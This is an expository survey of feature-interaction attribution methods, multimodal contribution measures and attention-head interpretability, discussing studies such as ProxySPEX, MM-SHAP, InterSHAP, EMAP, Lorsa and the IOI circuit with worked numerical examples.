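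The drawback is the number of model calls, which comes to about 38,000 for an input of 1,000 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced it roughly tenfold with a simpler procedure:

1. Hide random sets of features and record the language model's output for each.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, to predict the output from the mask.
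3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which is possible exactly, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two tasks.
4. Refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs if that improves the predictions.

ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, an additive fit that sets many scores to zero. It needed roughly a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations, but was only about three times faster for a small text classifier and five times faster for a model that matches images with captions. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to training examples and to attention heads.

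Random masks hide about half of a text, so these figures describe how the models respond to badly damaged inputs. An explanation could predict those responses well and still be wrong about the effect of changing a single word in the original text.

### What the search takes for granted

SPEX and ProxySPEX drop the additive assumption but make others. Both assume that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few features. ProxySPEX also works best when the subsets of a large interaction have large coefficients too. For example, if three words have a large joint coefficient, the pairs among them and the single words should also have large ones. Decision trees find such interactions easily because they split on one feature at a time, and each split must improve the prediction before the next can build on it.

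Butler and colleagues tested this last assumption on film reviews and captioned images. They ran SPEX until it explained more than 90% of the variation, then listed the largest coefficients. For each coefficient's set of features, they checked whether the subsets with one feature removed were also on the list. On average, more than 80% were. A stricter count, which required every subset to be on the list, gave lower figures as the list grew longer.

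This is decent evidence that a few interactions account for most of the variation in those tasks. However, SPEX can only detect the kind of structure it is designed to detect, and Butler and colleagues could only examine inputs on which it had succeeded. The pattern of subsets also comes partly from the Fourier expansion. When three features must all be present, the expansion gives every subset of them a coefficient of the same size, although a formula that multiplies the features needs only one term. So the high rate probably means that words tend to combine in ways where all are needed or any one is enough, not that the network builds large interactions out of smaller ones.

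An output that depends on whether an odd or even number of certain words is present would break the assumption that a set with a large coefficient has subsets with large coefficients too. Its only large coefficient, apart from the constant, is for the whole set of words. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random sets of five features, leaving out their subsets, and the boosted trees did poorly on it. SPEX doesn't need the subsets to have large coefficients, but it can fail if too many coefficients are large.

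### A three-way effect in a list of pairs

Many researchers stop at pairs because a table of pair scores is still readable. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a table can miss. It uses a model with three binary features that outputs 1 if an odd number of them equal 1 (three-way XOR). The paper replaces each missing feature with a fair coin flip.

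If any of the three features is missing, a coin flip sets its value and the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output is ½. No single feature or pair therefore changes the average. When all three are present, the output is exactly 0 or 1, a change of −½ or +½.

A pair's score depends on the index. Some indices assign each set only the effect that its subsets do not already explain. The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap do this for pairs if the researcher also uses them to score sets of three, and every pair then scores zero.

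The Shapley interaction index instead averages a pair's interaction over different contexts. The interaction between features 1 and 2 is 0 without feature 3 and +½ or −½ with it. The index weights these two contexts equally, so the pair scores +¼ or −¼. A model with three pair interactions of ¼ and no three-way effect would produce the same table.

Neither table of pairs shows that the three features act only as a trio, because the researcher stopped at pairs. An index that covers sets of three would show the missing ½ in its entry for the trio. Aghilar and colleagues' theorem applies when all of the interaction involves three or more features. They say it is not a general impossibility result, and they still call pair scores "a useful projection".

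Whether a model meets that condition depends partly on the values that replace missing features. Suppose all three features equal 1 and missing features are replaced with zeros. Each feature alone then changes the output by 1, each pair has an interaction of −2, and the trio has an interaction of +4. The effect is no longer confined to the trio, even though the rule is the same.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

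Aghilar and colleagues propose splitting each feature's contribution into three parts. They measure how much adding the feature to each possible set of other features reduces the model's error. The unique part is the smallest reduction. The redundant part is the reduction from the feature alone minus the smallest reduction, and the synergistic part is the largest reduction minus the reduction from the feature alone. The three parts add up to the largest reduction.

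The table applies these definitions to inputs whose features all equal 1. It replaces missing features with coin flips and uses squared error. Every feature in a row has the same profile.

| Rule | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| Either suffices | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| Each adds one half | ⅛ | ⅛ | 0 |
| Two-way XOR | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Three-way XOR | 0 | 0 | ½ |

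The profiles separate "both are needed" from "either suffices", which Shapley values do not. However, they show half of each feature's contribution as redundant under the third rule, even though that rule is purely additive. This happens because squared error falls more when the first feature corrects a large mistake than when the second corrects a smaller one. Two-way and three-way XOR also have identical profiles, so a profile can show that a feature needs partners but not how many or which ones. Aghilar and colleagues compute separate scores for pairs to help with this.

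The calculation needs the error for every subset, so for larger inputs the method uses a sample of subsets. The sample may miss the subset in which the feature helps least, which makes the unique part look too large. On chest X-rays, the method beat GradCAM, a standard heat-map method, on the deletion measure described earlier for scanned documents (0.269 against 0.332, where lower is better). But a random heat map also beat GradCAM, scoring 0.309, so this result is weak evidence for the method.

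### Averages and mechanisms

These results don't make Shapley values wrong as averages. Two features in a product contribute equally, so it is reasonable to give each half of the output. Sivill and Flach likewise grant that equal scores for the three features in X₁ + 2X₂X₃ make sense as measures of how much each contributed to the change in the prediction. But they object that the scores misdescribe the model's behaviour, since changing X₂ or X₃ would affect the output twice as much as changing X₁.

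Insertion error and faithfulness test whether scores predict the output when features are missing, which Shapley values are not guaranteed to do. Butler and colleagues cite results in which SHAP scores for long texts predicted a model's outputs on masked text less accurately than a constant would. Such scores can't be used to forecast what a model will do with part of a text, but they may still divide the credit for the full text correctly.

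Most people consult an explanation to learn what would happen if something were different, and an average contribution can mislead them about that. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares each feature's effect on its own with its effect alongside the rest of the input. The comparison determines whether the feature is labeled inactive, standalone, amplified by the others, redundant, switched off by another feature, or reversed in direction. Across eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels.

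Pair scores can also be the same for different kinds of interaction. Suppose a model outputs 1 when either of two binary features is 1. If both are 1, they are substitutes, and their interaction score with coin-flip replacements is −¼. The score is also −¼ when the model needs both features to be 1 and only one is, but here the feature that is 0 blocks the other.

Oh's labels depend on thresholds he chose for how large an effect must be to count. He found that his rules worked about as well when applied to Shapley interaction values as when applied to his own measurements. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself. The person's other characteristics weakened the effect of smoking on the predicted cost below a body-mass index of 30 and strengthened it above 30.

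## Importance scores for whole modalities

Many models take more than one kind of data, or modality, such as a photograph and a question about it. The modalities are a ready-made grouping of the input features. People often ask how much a prediction relies on each modality, because a model given two may have learned to use only one. For example, a model that answers questions about photographs can do well by replying "two" whenever a question begins "How many", since that is the most common answer in its training data. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) call this unimodal collapse in *MM-SHAP*.

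The simplest way to measure how much a model relies on a modality is to delete that modality and see how far accuracy falls. This fails on a standard task, judging whether a caption matches an image. If the caption is wrong, the correct answer is "no match", and a model will usually give that answer without the image too. Accuracy stays the same, so the image looks irrelevant even if the model compared it with the caption. Two earlier studies that relied on accuracy reached opposite conclusions, one that models depend mostly on text and the other that they depend mostly on images. Parcalabescu and Frank suspect that relying on accuracy partly explains the disagreement.

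### Whole modalities or sums of patches and words

Shapley values avoid this problem because they measure changes in the model's output, whether or not the output is correct. A researcher can treat the whole image as one unit and the whole text as another, which leaves only four inputs to test: nothing, image only, text only and both. MM-SHAP instead computes a Shapley value φ for every image patch and every word, and then adds them up by modality:

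text share = Σ|φ(word)| / ( Σ|φ(word)| + Σ|φ(patch)| )

Because of the absolute values, a word that lowers the output counts as much as one that raises it.

The two approaches can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose one image patch raises the output by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.3, a single word raises it by 0.1, and these effects add up. Scored as whole units, the image gets 0 and the text gets 0.1. By summing absolute values, MM-SHAP gives the image 0.6 out of 0.7, or 86%.

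A modality's share also depends on how many pieces it is divided into. If a model outputs 1 when all 16 image patches and all 4 words are present, and 0 otherwise, each piece has a Shapley value of 1/20 and the text's share is 20%. If the image and the text are each treated as one piece, each gets half. Parcalabescu and Frank guard against this by using more and smaller patches for longer texts, so the same image can be divided differently depending on the length of its caption.

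Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to six models that process images and text. On photographs with correct captions, the text share was 50% for CLIP, 36% for LXMERT and between 57% and 64% for four versions of ALBEF, so the models do not all rely more on the same modality. With random captions, LXMERT's text share rose to 63%. On a counting task, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69% to 43% when the correct captions used larger numbers than the false ones, but its text share barely changed. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this stability a strength because they wanted a measure independent of accuracy, but it also means that the text share cannot be used to detect when a model starts to fail.

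MM-SHAP does less well on a test with a known answer. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired images of coloured digits with text records containing an unrelated number, and trained a classifier to report the digit in the image. The table shows how several methods divided the credit, averaged over 100 inputs. The last two methods treat each modality as one unit and report a joint contribution separately.

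| Method | Image | Text | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 45% | 55% | not measured |
| KernelSHAP, summed by modality | 63% | 37% | not measured |
| InterSHAP | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 88% | 5% | 7% |

MM-SHAP ranked the image first for only 28% of inputs. On a second classifier, trained to report the number in the text, it ranked the text first for 97%. MM-SHAP probably favours text partly because it adds up absolute values, so small errors cannot cancel. Fifty irrelevant words whose estimated scores are each off by 0.01 would add 0.5 to the text's total. Hasić and colleagues developed the method in the last row, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they knew which modality each classifier needed.

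### Two models with the same scores

Even exact scores for whole modalities can fail to show whether a model combines the modalities or uses each one separately. Model A judges whether an image and a caption match, so it can only guess unless it has both. Model B draws separate evidence from each. The table gives their outputs for the four possible inputs.

| | Nothing | Image only | Text only | Both |
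|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

With two units there are only two orders to average over, so the Shapley value of the image is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25 for B. The text also scores 0.25 in both models. The interaction is

output with both − output with image − output with text + output with nothing

which is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for A and 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0 for B. The whole effect in A is interaction, which the Shapley values split equally between the modalities. The difference matters in use. If the image fails to load, B can still lean towards the right answer, while A is back to guessing.

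### Predictions without the interactions

An early way to detect the joint part was EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), which Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, designed for models of images and text. EMAP replaces a model's predictions with the closest ones that a sum of an image score and a text score could produce. For a given image and text, the new prediction is

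average output for this text with every image + average output for this image with every text − average output over all pairs

A researcher then compares the accuracy of the old and new predictions. Suppose model A receives two images and their two captions, and outputs 1 for the matching pairs and 0 for the others. All three averages are ½, so EMAP predicts ½ for every pair and no longer distinguishes the matching pairs from the others. EMAP would not change B's predictions, because they are already a sum.

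Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on tasks that require both modalities. On an artificial task that depends on the product of two vectors, EMAP lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99% to 54%, close to chance. On two sets of questions about photographs, it lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70% to 41% and from 60% to 41%. They then tested it on seven tasks based on social media posts, such as predicting the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On six of these, EMAP barely lowered the best model's performance.

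On one of the sentiment tasks, a model capable of combining the modalities scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a purely additive one. The better model still scored 80.7% after EMAP had removed the interactions between modalities, so most of the gain must have come from better use of each modality separately. Without EMAP, a researcher might have credited the gain to interactions.

A model can keep its accuracy under EMAP and still compute an interaction. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if an image has one property and the text has another, and the four combinations are equally common. EMAP's predictions are 0.75 when both properties are present, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is. With a cut-off of 0.5, every label stays the same. EMAP therefore shows whether interactions change a model's decisions on a particular dataset, but it doesn't measure the size of the interaction or identify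 which parts of the image and text are involved.

### The share of the output that is joint

InterSHAP measures the size of the interaction directly from the four outputs in the table for A and B. For a whole dataset, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, give a formula that for two modalities comes to

joint share = |J| / ( |I| + |T| + |J| )

where *I* is the average change from adding the image to nothing, *T* is the same for the text, and *J* is the average interaction. A's share on matching pairs is 100% and B's is 0%.

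Chen and colleagues used InterSHAP to check a training method that rewards a model for doing better than the average of its single-modality predictions. In three tests on video with sound, the joint share was higher under this method than under an older one, rising from 5% to 10%, from 5% to 9% and from 12% to 18%. InterSHAP does not use the correct answers, so a higher share could come from interactions that don't help the model answer correctly. They therefore also looked at clips that the model's sound-only and picture-only predictors both got wrong. The full model got more of these clips right after the new training, for example 13% instead of 7% in a test on recognising events.

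The formula averages before it takes absolute values, so opposite interactions cancel. When the caption is wrong, A's output for "match" drops from 0.5 to 0 once it has both inputs, an interaction of −0.5. Over equal numbers of right and wrong captions, *I*, *T* and *J* are all zero and the share is undefined, even though A only compares the two modalities. Explaining the label that A chooses, instead of always explaining "match", avoids the problem.

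The joint share also depends on the scale of the output. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts the survival of brain cancer patients from tissue images and gene activity. The paper uses the logarithm of the predicted risk as the output, because using the risk itself would create interactions that the network had not learned. If the baseline risk is 1 and each modality doubles it, the risk is 1 with neither modality, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, which gives an interaction of 1. The base-2 logarithms of these risks are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which give an interaction of 0.

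In August 2026, Hasić and colleagues proposed counterfactual modality attribution, which replaces a missing modality with an edited version of the original rather than an average or an unrelated image. Generative models make small edits to the image and the text until the classifier's prediction changes. The method then runs the classifier on the four combinations of original and edited inputs and computes three signed numbers: the effect of restoring the original image, the effect of restoring the original text, and their interaction.

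On the digit classifiers, this method and InterSHAP both identified the right modality for every input, so the edits gave no advantage there, but they did help locate the evidence within a modality. Hasić and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays in which a small hospital marker on some images indicated the label "abnormal". The marker raised the image's average share from 19% to 78%. The overlap between the edited region and the marker scored 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.15 for the best alternative.

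These shortcuts were planted. Each explanation takes about a minute on one graphics processor, and the scores depend on which edits the search happens to find. Hasić and colleagues flag predictions whose scores are unusual for the model, so their method would miss a shortcut the model uses all the time.

### Unique, shared and synergistic information

An interaction of zero can hide two effects that cancel, because modalities that repeat each other push it down and modalities that need each other push it up. Partial information decomposition tries to keep these apart. It starts from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and splits the information that two modalities carry about an output *Y* into four parts:

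I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

*R* is information that either modality supplies, *U₁* and *U₂* are unique to one modality, and *S* is synergy, which requires both. To calculate them, a researcher considers every joint distribution *q* that preserves each modality's own relationship with the output but lets the relationship between the modalities vary. Then

U₁ = min I_q(X₁; Y | X₂) and S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − min I_q(X₁, X₂; Y)

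with both minimums taken over *q*, and *U₂* defined like *U₁*. The rest is *R*. If *Y* is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, the single bit of information is all synergy. If the two inputs are copies of one coin and *Y* is too, the bit is all redundancy.

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) estimates these parts from clusters of a model's internal activations. For four models on five benchmarks, the text's contribution ranged from 49% to 65%. But the final score for a modality is its unique information divided by the total unique information, which leaves out the synergy the method has already estimated. In the paper's test with two independent random inputs, each input scored about 50% whether the inputs were added or multiplied, which is the same problem as with models A and B.

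Adding noise to the images raised their measured contribution from 43% to 45%, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the image supplied better evidence. Because the method measures statistical association without removing any input, a modality's score can also include information that the model never uses.

### Which patch and which word

A single joint score also doesn't show which parts of the image and text interact. Suppose two models correctly judge that a caption about a dog matches a photograph. One connects the word "dog" with the dog in the photograph, and the other connects it with a watermark in the corner. Both could still have identical image and text scores and the same interaction score of 0.5.

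*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, March 2026) gives the example of a film whose poster shows a piano. A model that predicts the genre from the piano together with the word "piano" in the plot summary works differently from one that relies mostly on the text. The paper argues that methods that compress each modality into one vector before looking for interactions can't show which image patch interacts with which word.

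MultiSHAP, by Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, already scored such pairs. For a patch *p* and a word *w*, it averages

v(S ∪ {p, w}) − v(S ∪ {p}) − v(S ∪ {w}) + v(S)

over random sets *S* of the other patches and words, where *v* is the model's output. The result is a table with a row for each patch and a column for each word. For a photograph of a baby holding a banana, the caption's interactions with the banana were mostly positive. When the caption named a watermelon instead, they turned negative.

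Such examples are easy to read, but the summary figures are less convincing. Wang and Wang report the positive interactions as a fraction of the total size of all interactions. This fraction averaged between 0.52 and 0.56 across four datasets, with 500 examples from each. Random numbers scattered evenly around zero would give 0.5. The fraction was higher for patients with a genetic syndrome that strongly affects the face (0.61) than for patients with one that does not (0.54), which is in the expected direction. MultiSHAP took 70 seconds per example on a laptop. Because it scores only pairs, it cannot isolate a three-way effect.

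Kim and colleagues tested whether the model relies on high-scoring pairs. They built a network with separate modules for unique, synergistic and redundant evidence, then paired the most important tenth of the features in each modality with those in other modalities. They removed 5% of these pairs, either at random or by interaction score. The table shows the results for the synergy module on three tasks.

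| Task | Nothing removed | Random pairs removed | Top-scoring pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre (F1 score) | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Type of app screen (accuracy) | 0.548 | 0.514 | 0.480 |
| Hate speech in tweets (accuracy) | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.680 |

Removing the top-scoring pairs did clearly more damage than removing random pairs on app screens, and slightly more on films. On tweets it did no more damage, although Kim and colleagues describe the effect as consistent. The results come from one trained network per task. The two selections may also have removed different numbers of patches and words, because one patch can belong to many pairs. Kim and colleagues trained the modules to specialise in different kinds of evidence, so they built in the division between unique, synergistic and redundant parts, and an ordinary network may not have it.

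### Modalities inside the network

A large score for the image doesn't mean that a large part of the network deals with images. Whether the network processes image and text separately or together also doesn't determine whether their effects on the output are additive. CLIP processes the image and the text in two separate networks and combines the results only at the end, by multiplying them, so the effect of the image depends on the text. LXMERT has layers in which information passes between image regions and words. But when Hessel and Lee used a version of it to predict which of two Reddit posts would be more popular, removing the interactions between image and text lowered the best accuracy only from 64.2% to 64.1%.

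Many newer models pass image and text tokens through the same layers. Scores for the inputs can't show whether particular neurons or attention heads in those layers specialise in one modality. Finding that out requires examining the components themselves.

### When a data source may be missing

Whole modalities are the right units to score when an entire modality may be missing. A doctor deciding whether to order a brain scan wants to know whether the result could change a prediction. Scores for individual pixels don't help with that decision, because the scan hasn't been taken yet.

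In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied this with models that predict whether mild cognitive impairment will develop into Alzheimer's disease within three years. He took 307 patients with complete records and hid every combination of four costly modalities, including brain scans and spinal fluid tests. He then answered the doctor's question directly by restoring the hidden data and measuring how far each prediction moved.

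Shapley values for the modalities were a poor substitute. Kamalov compared five ways of handling missing data and found that 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to modalities the model had not received. With all four hidden, the share was 28% to 45%. Filling gaps with the average patient's values reduced the share to 0% only when the reference input used the same averages, because replacing a filled-in value with the reference value then changed nothing. With a sample of real patients as the reference, the share was 18%.

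Such a score can still describe the calculation correctly, because the filled-in values did affect the output, but it misleads a reader who takes it as evidence about the patient. Kamalov also had language models turn the scores into short reports for doctors. Before he added a step that checked the reports against the prediction model, the open-weight language models were right only 27% to 41% of the time about whether a missing test would change the prediction.

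## Attention heads as units of explanation

Attention heads are a ready-made division of an attention layer, much as modalities are of a model's input, and most studies have explained attention one head at a time. A head first computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much each position in the text receives from itself and from every earlier position. It turns the current token's vector into a query and the vector at each available position into a key. The better a query and a key match, the higher the attention score, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then computes a value from the vector at each available position, sums the values using these weights, and writes the result into the residual stream. The learned query and key weights therefore control where a head reads from, and the learned value and output weights control what information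 it moves.

### Why heads became the default unit

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give two reasons why heads appeal to researchers. An attention pattern is a table showing which tokens receive information from which, so people can read it directly. The heads in a layer also work independently, so a researcher can switch one off while the others keep running. Early studies found heads whose patterns followed grammar, such as one that linked verbs to their direct objects ("baked" to "cake"). But in 2019 researchers showed that very different patterns could lead to the same prediction, and that removing the tokens with the highest attention weights often changed little. A readable pattern was poor evidence of what a model used, so researchers turned to removing heads.

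In the same year, Michel and colleagues set the output of each of the 144 heads in the language model BERT to zero, one head at a time, and found that most contributed little. Kadem and Zheng point out that such a result is ambiguous, because a head whose removal has little effect may be useless or may have a substitute.

### Induction heads

The best-known kind of head is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter". It depends on an earlier layer's previous-token head, which copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "Potter" then holds a record that "Harry" came just before it. When "Harry" appears again, the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "Potter" and copies it to the output.

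The name "induction head" therefore describes what one head does in combination with another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a case where the combination changed. They trained small transformers with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character of the same class as one of the first two, which the model had to label. Early in training, the model used the character-label pairings shown in the sequence, as an induction head would. Later it relied on memorised pairings and used the sequence only to identify which labels were available.

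Both strategies used the same second-layer heads. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. The main change was in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. If a researcher had labelled the second-layer heads early on, the labels would have become wrong even though those heads hardly changed.

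In the same model, a head's apparent importance depends greatly on which connection a researcher cuts. On a test of the later strategy, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.5%. Cutting those heads' influence on the second layer's keys lowered it to 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

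The other early landmark is the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task, called indirect object identification (IOI). Its 26 heads have distinct roles. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

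This circuit also provided the first clear evidence that heads can mislead as units of explanation. When the researchers removed the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy "Mary". These backup heads can respond because they read a residual stream that the removal has changed. A circuit drawn only from heads that are active in a normal run would omit the backups, although they explain why the model still works after the name movers are removed.

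### More attention units than heads

Backup heads are still whole heads with recognisable jobs. A more serious problem arises if the jobs don't correspond to heads at all. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility attention superposition. On this hypothesis, an attention layer contains many elementary attention units, each moving one kind of information between certain tokens. A unit may be spread across several heads, and parts of several units may share a head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads involved.

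Attention heads can work together because their outputs add up. Suppose one head writes *a* + *b* into the residual stream and another writes *a* − *b*. The sum is 2*a*, so the pair transmits only *a*, but a researcher who studies either head alone will also find *b* and may try to explain it.

Jermyn et al. (2024), cited by He et al., constructed a case in which five known attention units share two heads. Any description that gives each head a single job is wrong in this case. The example shows that attention superposition is possible, but not that it is common in trained language models. The evidence from trained models is less direct. For example, "successor" heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also help complete acronyms and compare numbers.

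To look for the units themselves, He and colleagues developed low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of small heads, trained together to reproduce the layer's output. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads in each layer. Each Lorsa head can write in only one direction, and only the 64 most active ones contribute at any position.

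Some of the resulting units are easy to describe. When Llama-3.1-8B receives "36+62=", three Lorsa heads pass on information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three descriptions.

He and colleagues then estimated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributed to each Lorsa head, and counted how many original heads it took to account for more than 90% of the total. The main text gives the share of units that extend over several heads as about 25%, but the detailed count in the appendix is about half:

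| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

The 25% would match either the units that need three or more heads or those that need exactly two. Either figure depends on the 90% threshold, because a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as shared.

Another experiment by He and colleagues weakens the case for shared units. They trained a version of Lorsa with its query and key weights fixed to those of the original heads, so every unit had to use a single head's attention pattern. The share of the layer's output that Lorsa failed to reproduce rose only from 11.2% to 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa normally learns patterns that the original heads lack. But units tied to single heads did nearly as well, so accurate reproduction alone is weak evidence that the real units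 cross heads.

### One behaviour across several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues studied the question through the weights of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces called parameter subcomponents. Each matrix in an attention layer holds the weights of all the heads side by side, so one subcomponent can span several heads.

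With the query and key weights split up in this way, the attention score in head *h* becomes a sum over all pairs of a query piece *c* and a key piece *d*:

score = Σ q_c × M_h(c, d, distance) × k_d

Here q_c is how strongly the current token activates the query piece, and k_d is how strongly the other token activates the key piece. The middle factor is how well the two pieces match in head *h* at the given distance between the tokens. Only this factor depends on the head, so one pair of pieces can produce similar behaviour in several heads.

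Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the source of previous-token attention. By the usual standard, head 1 in layer 1 (L1H1) is an obvious previous-token head, since it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. But other heads in the same layer also give that token considerable attention. The query piece and key piece with the largest weights, numbered 316 and 329, were likely candidates for a shared source. The method rated them as necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Both have their largest weights in L1H1 but also have substantial weights in other heads.

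Bushnaq and colleagues call the spread of weights only weak evidence that heads share a computation. Most query and key pieces in the layer have some weight in every head, but a weight has no effect if the tokens never activate it or if nothing later uses the result. The matching factor is more informative. In L1H1 and several other heads, this pair's factor is high at short distances and low or negative at long ones, as expected of pieces that direct attention to recent tokens.

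The strong evidence comes from ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues removed query pieces one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Piece 316 also interacts with other key pieces, so they separately removed only its pairing with key piece 329 from the attention scores of individual prompts. Attention to recent tokens then disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

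On this evidence, "L1H1 is the previous-token head" describes the strongest instance of a behaviour that most heads in the layer share. The experiment measured attention rather than the model's predictions, so it does not show that the model uses these heads for the same purpose. The method also favours explanations with few active pieces. If several heads respond to the same direction in the residual stream, one piece covering all of them counts as simpler than a separate piece for each, so the search is biased towards units that span several heads.

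The heads also seem to differ in what information they carry over. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that each head's value weights read, and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. This is weak evidence that several heads fetch different information from the same recent tokens. If so, the heads share where they read from, but what each one fetches may still be worth describing separately.

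L1H1 also takes part in several behaviours, including one that is spread across several heads. The same query piece, 316, pairs with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, and the distance varies by head. L1H4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, L1H0 and L1H5 to ones a few tokens back, and L1H1 mainly attends more to its own position when it is at a boundary.

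### A detector mainly in two heads

Some behaviours in that layer are less widely shared. Query piece 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It mostly affects the output when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem", and matters much less after "she" or "they". It matches two key pieces, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it", so it has little to match when none of these words appears earlier in the text.

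The weights of this query piece are largest in L1H3, smaller in L1H5 and negligible elsewhere. On actual prompts, its interaction with the "it" piece was also strongest in L1H3, weak in L1H5 and almost absent in other heads. A researcher who studied L1H3 as a unit could therefore have found most of this detector. The detector is crude and often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

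The evidence here is weaker than for previous-token attention, because removing query pieces one by one could not confirm it. Removing piece 308 did not visibly change average attention, but a piece that matters on only a few tokens would barely change an average over all of them. The value pieces that tend to be active with the detector are also not confined to particular heads, so the information it fetches may still pass through several heads.

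### Testing heads in groups

A researcher can also keep heads as units and measure how they interact. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten heads of the IOI circuit, using their method of dividing each contribution into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. They ran GPT-2 with each of the 1,024 combinations of these heads, replaced the missing heads with averages, and measured how strongly the model favored the right name over the wrong one. The table shows six of the heads. The "alone" column gives the effect of adding a head when the other nine are missing.

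| Head (layer.head) | Role | Alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

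Head 10.0 makes the answer slightly worse by itself, but improves it by about 0.8 in the most favourable combination. Testing heads one at a time would miss this improvement. Head 9.6 shows the opposite pattern, making the answer worse by 1.21 in the least favourable combination. Aghilar and colleagues connect this with backup behaviour, but a negative score does not show that a substitute exists. A name mover might get a negative score simply by copying "John" when the heads that steer it away from "John" are missing.

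The roles of two heads did not reliably predict how they interacted. The clearest substitutes were a duplicate-token head and an induction head, with a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy, which makes sense because both detect the repeated name. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but in their figures the average synergy is higher than the average redundancy, at 0.27 against 0.17 for name movers and 0.20 against 0.04 for S-inhibition heads. By contrast, Chen, Yang and colleagues found on the same task that connections that could replace each other came almost entirely from components with the same function. The two studies are hard to compare directly because each of Aghilar and colleagues' pair scores is the largest value over all combinations of the other eight heads.

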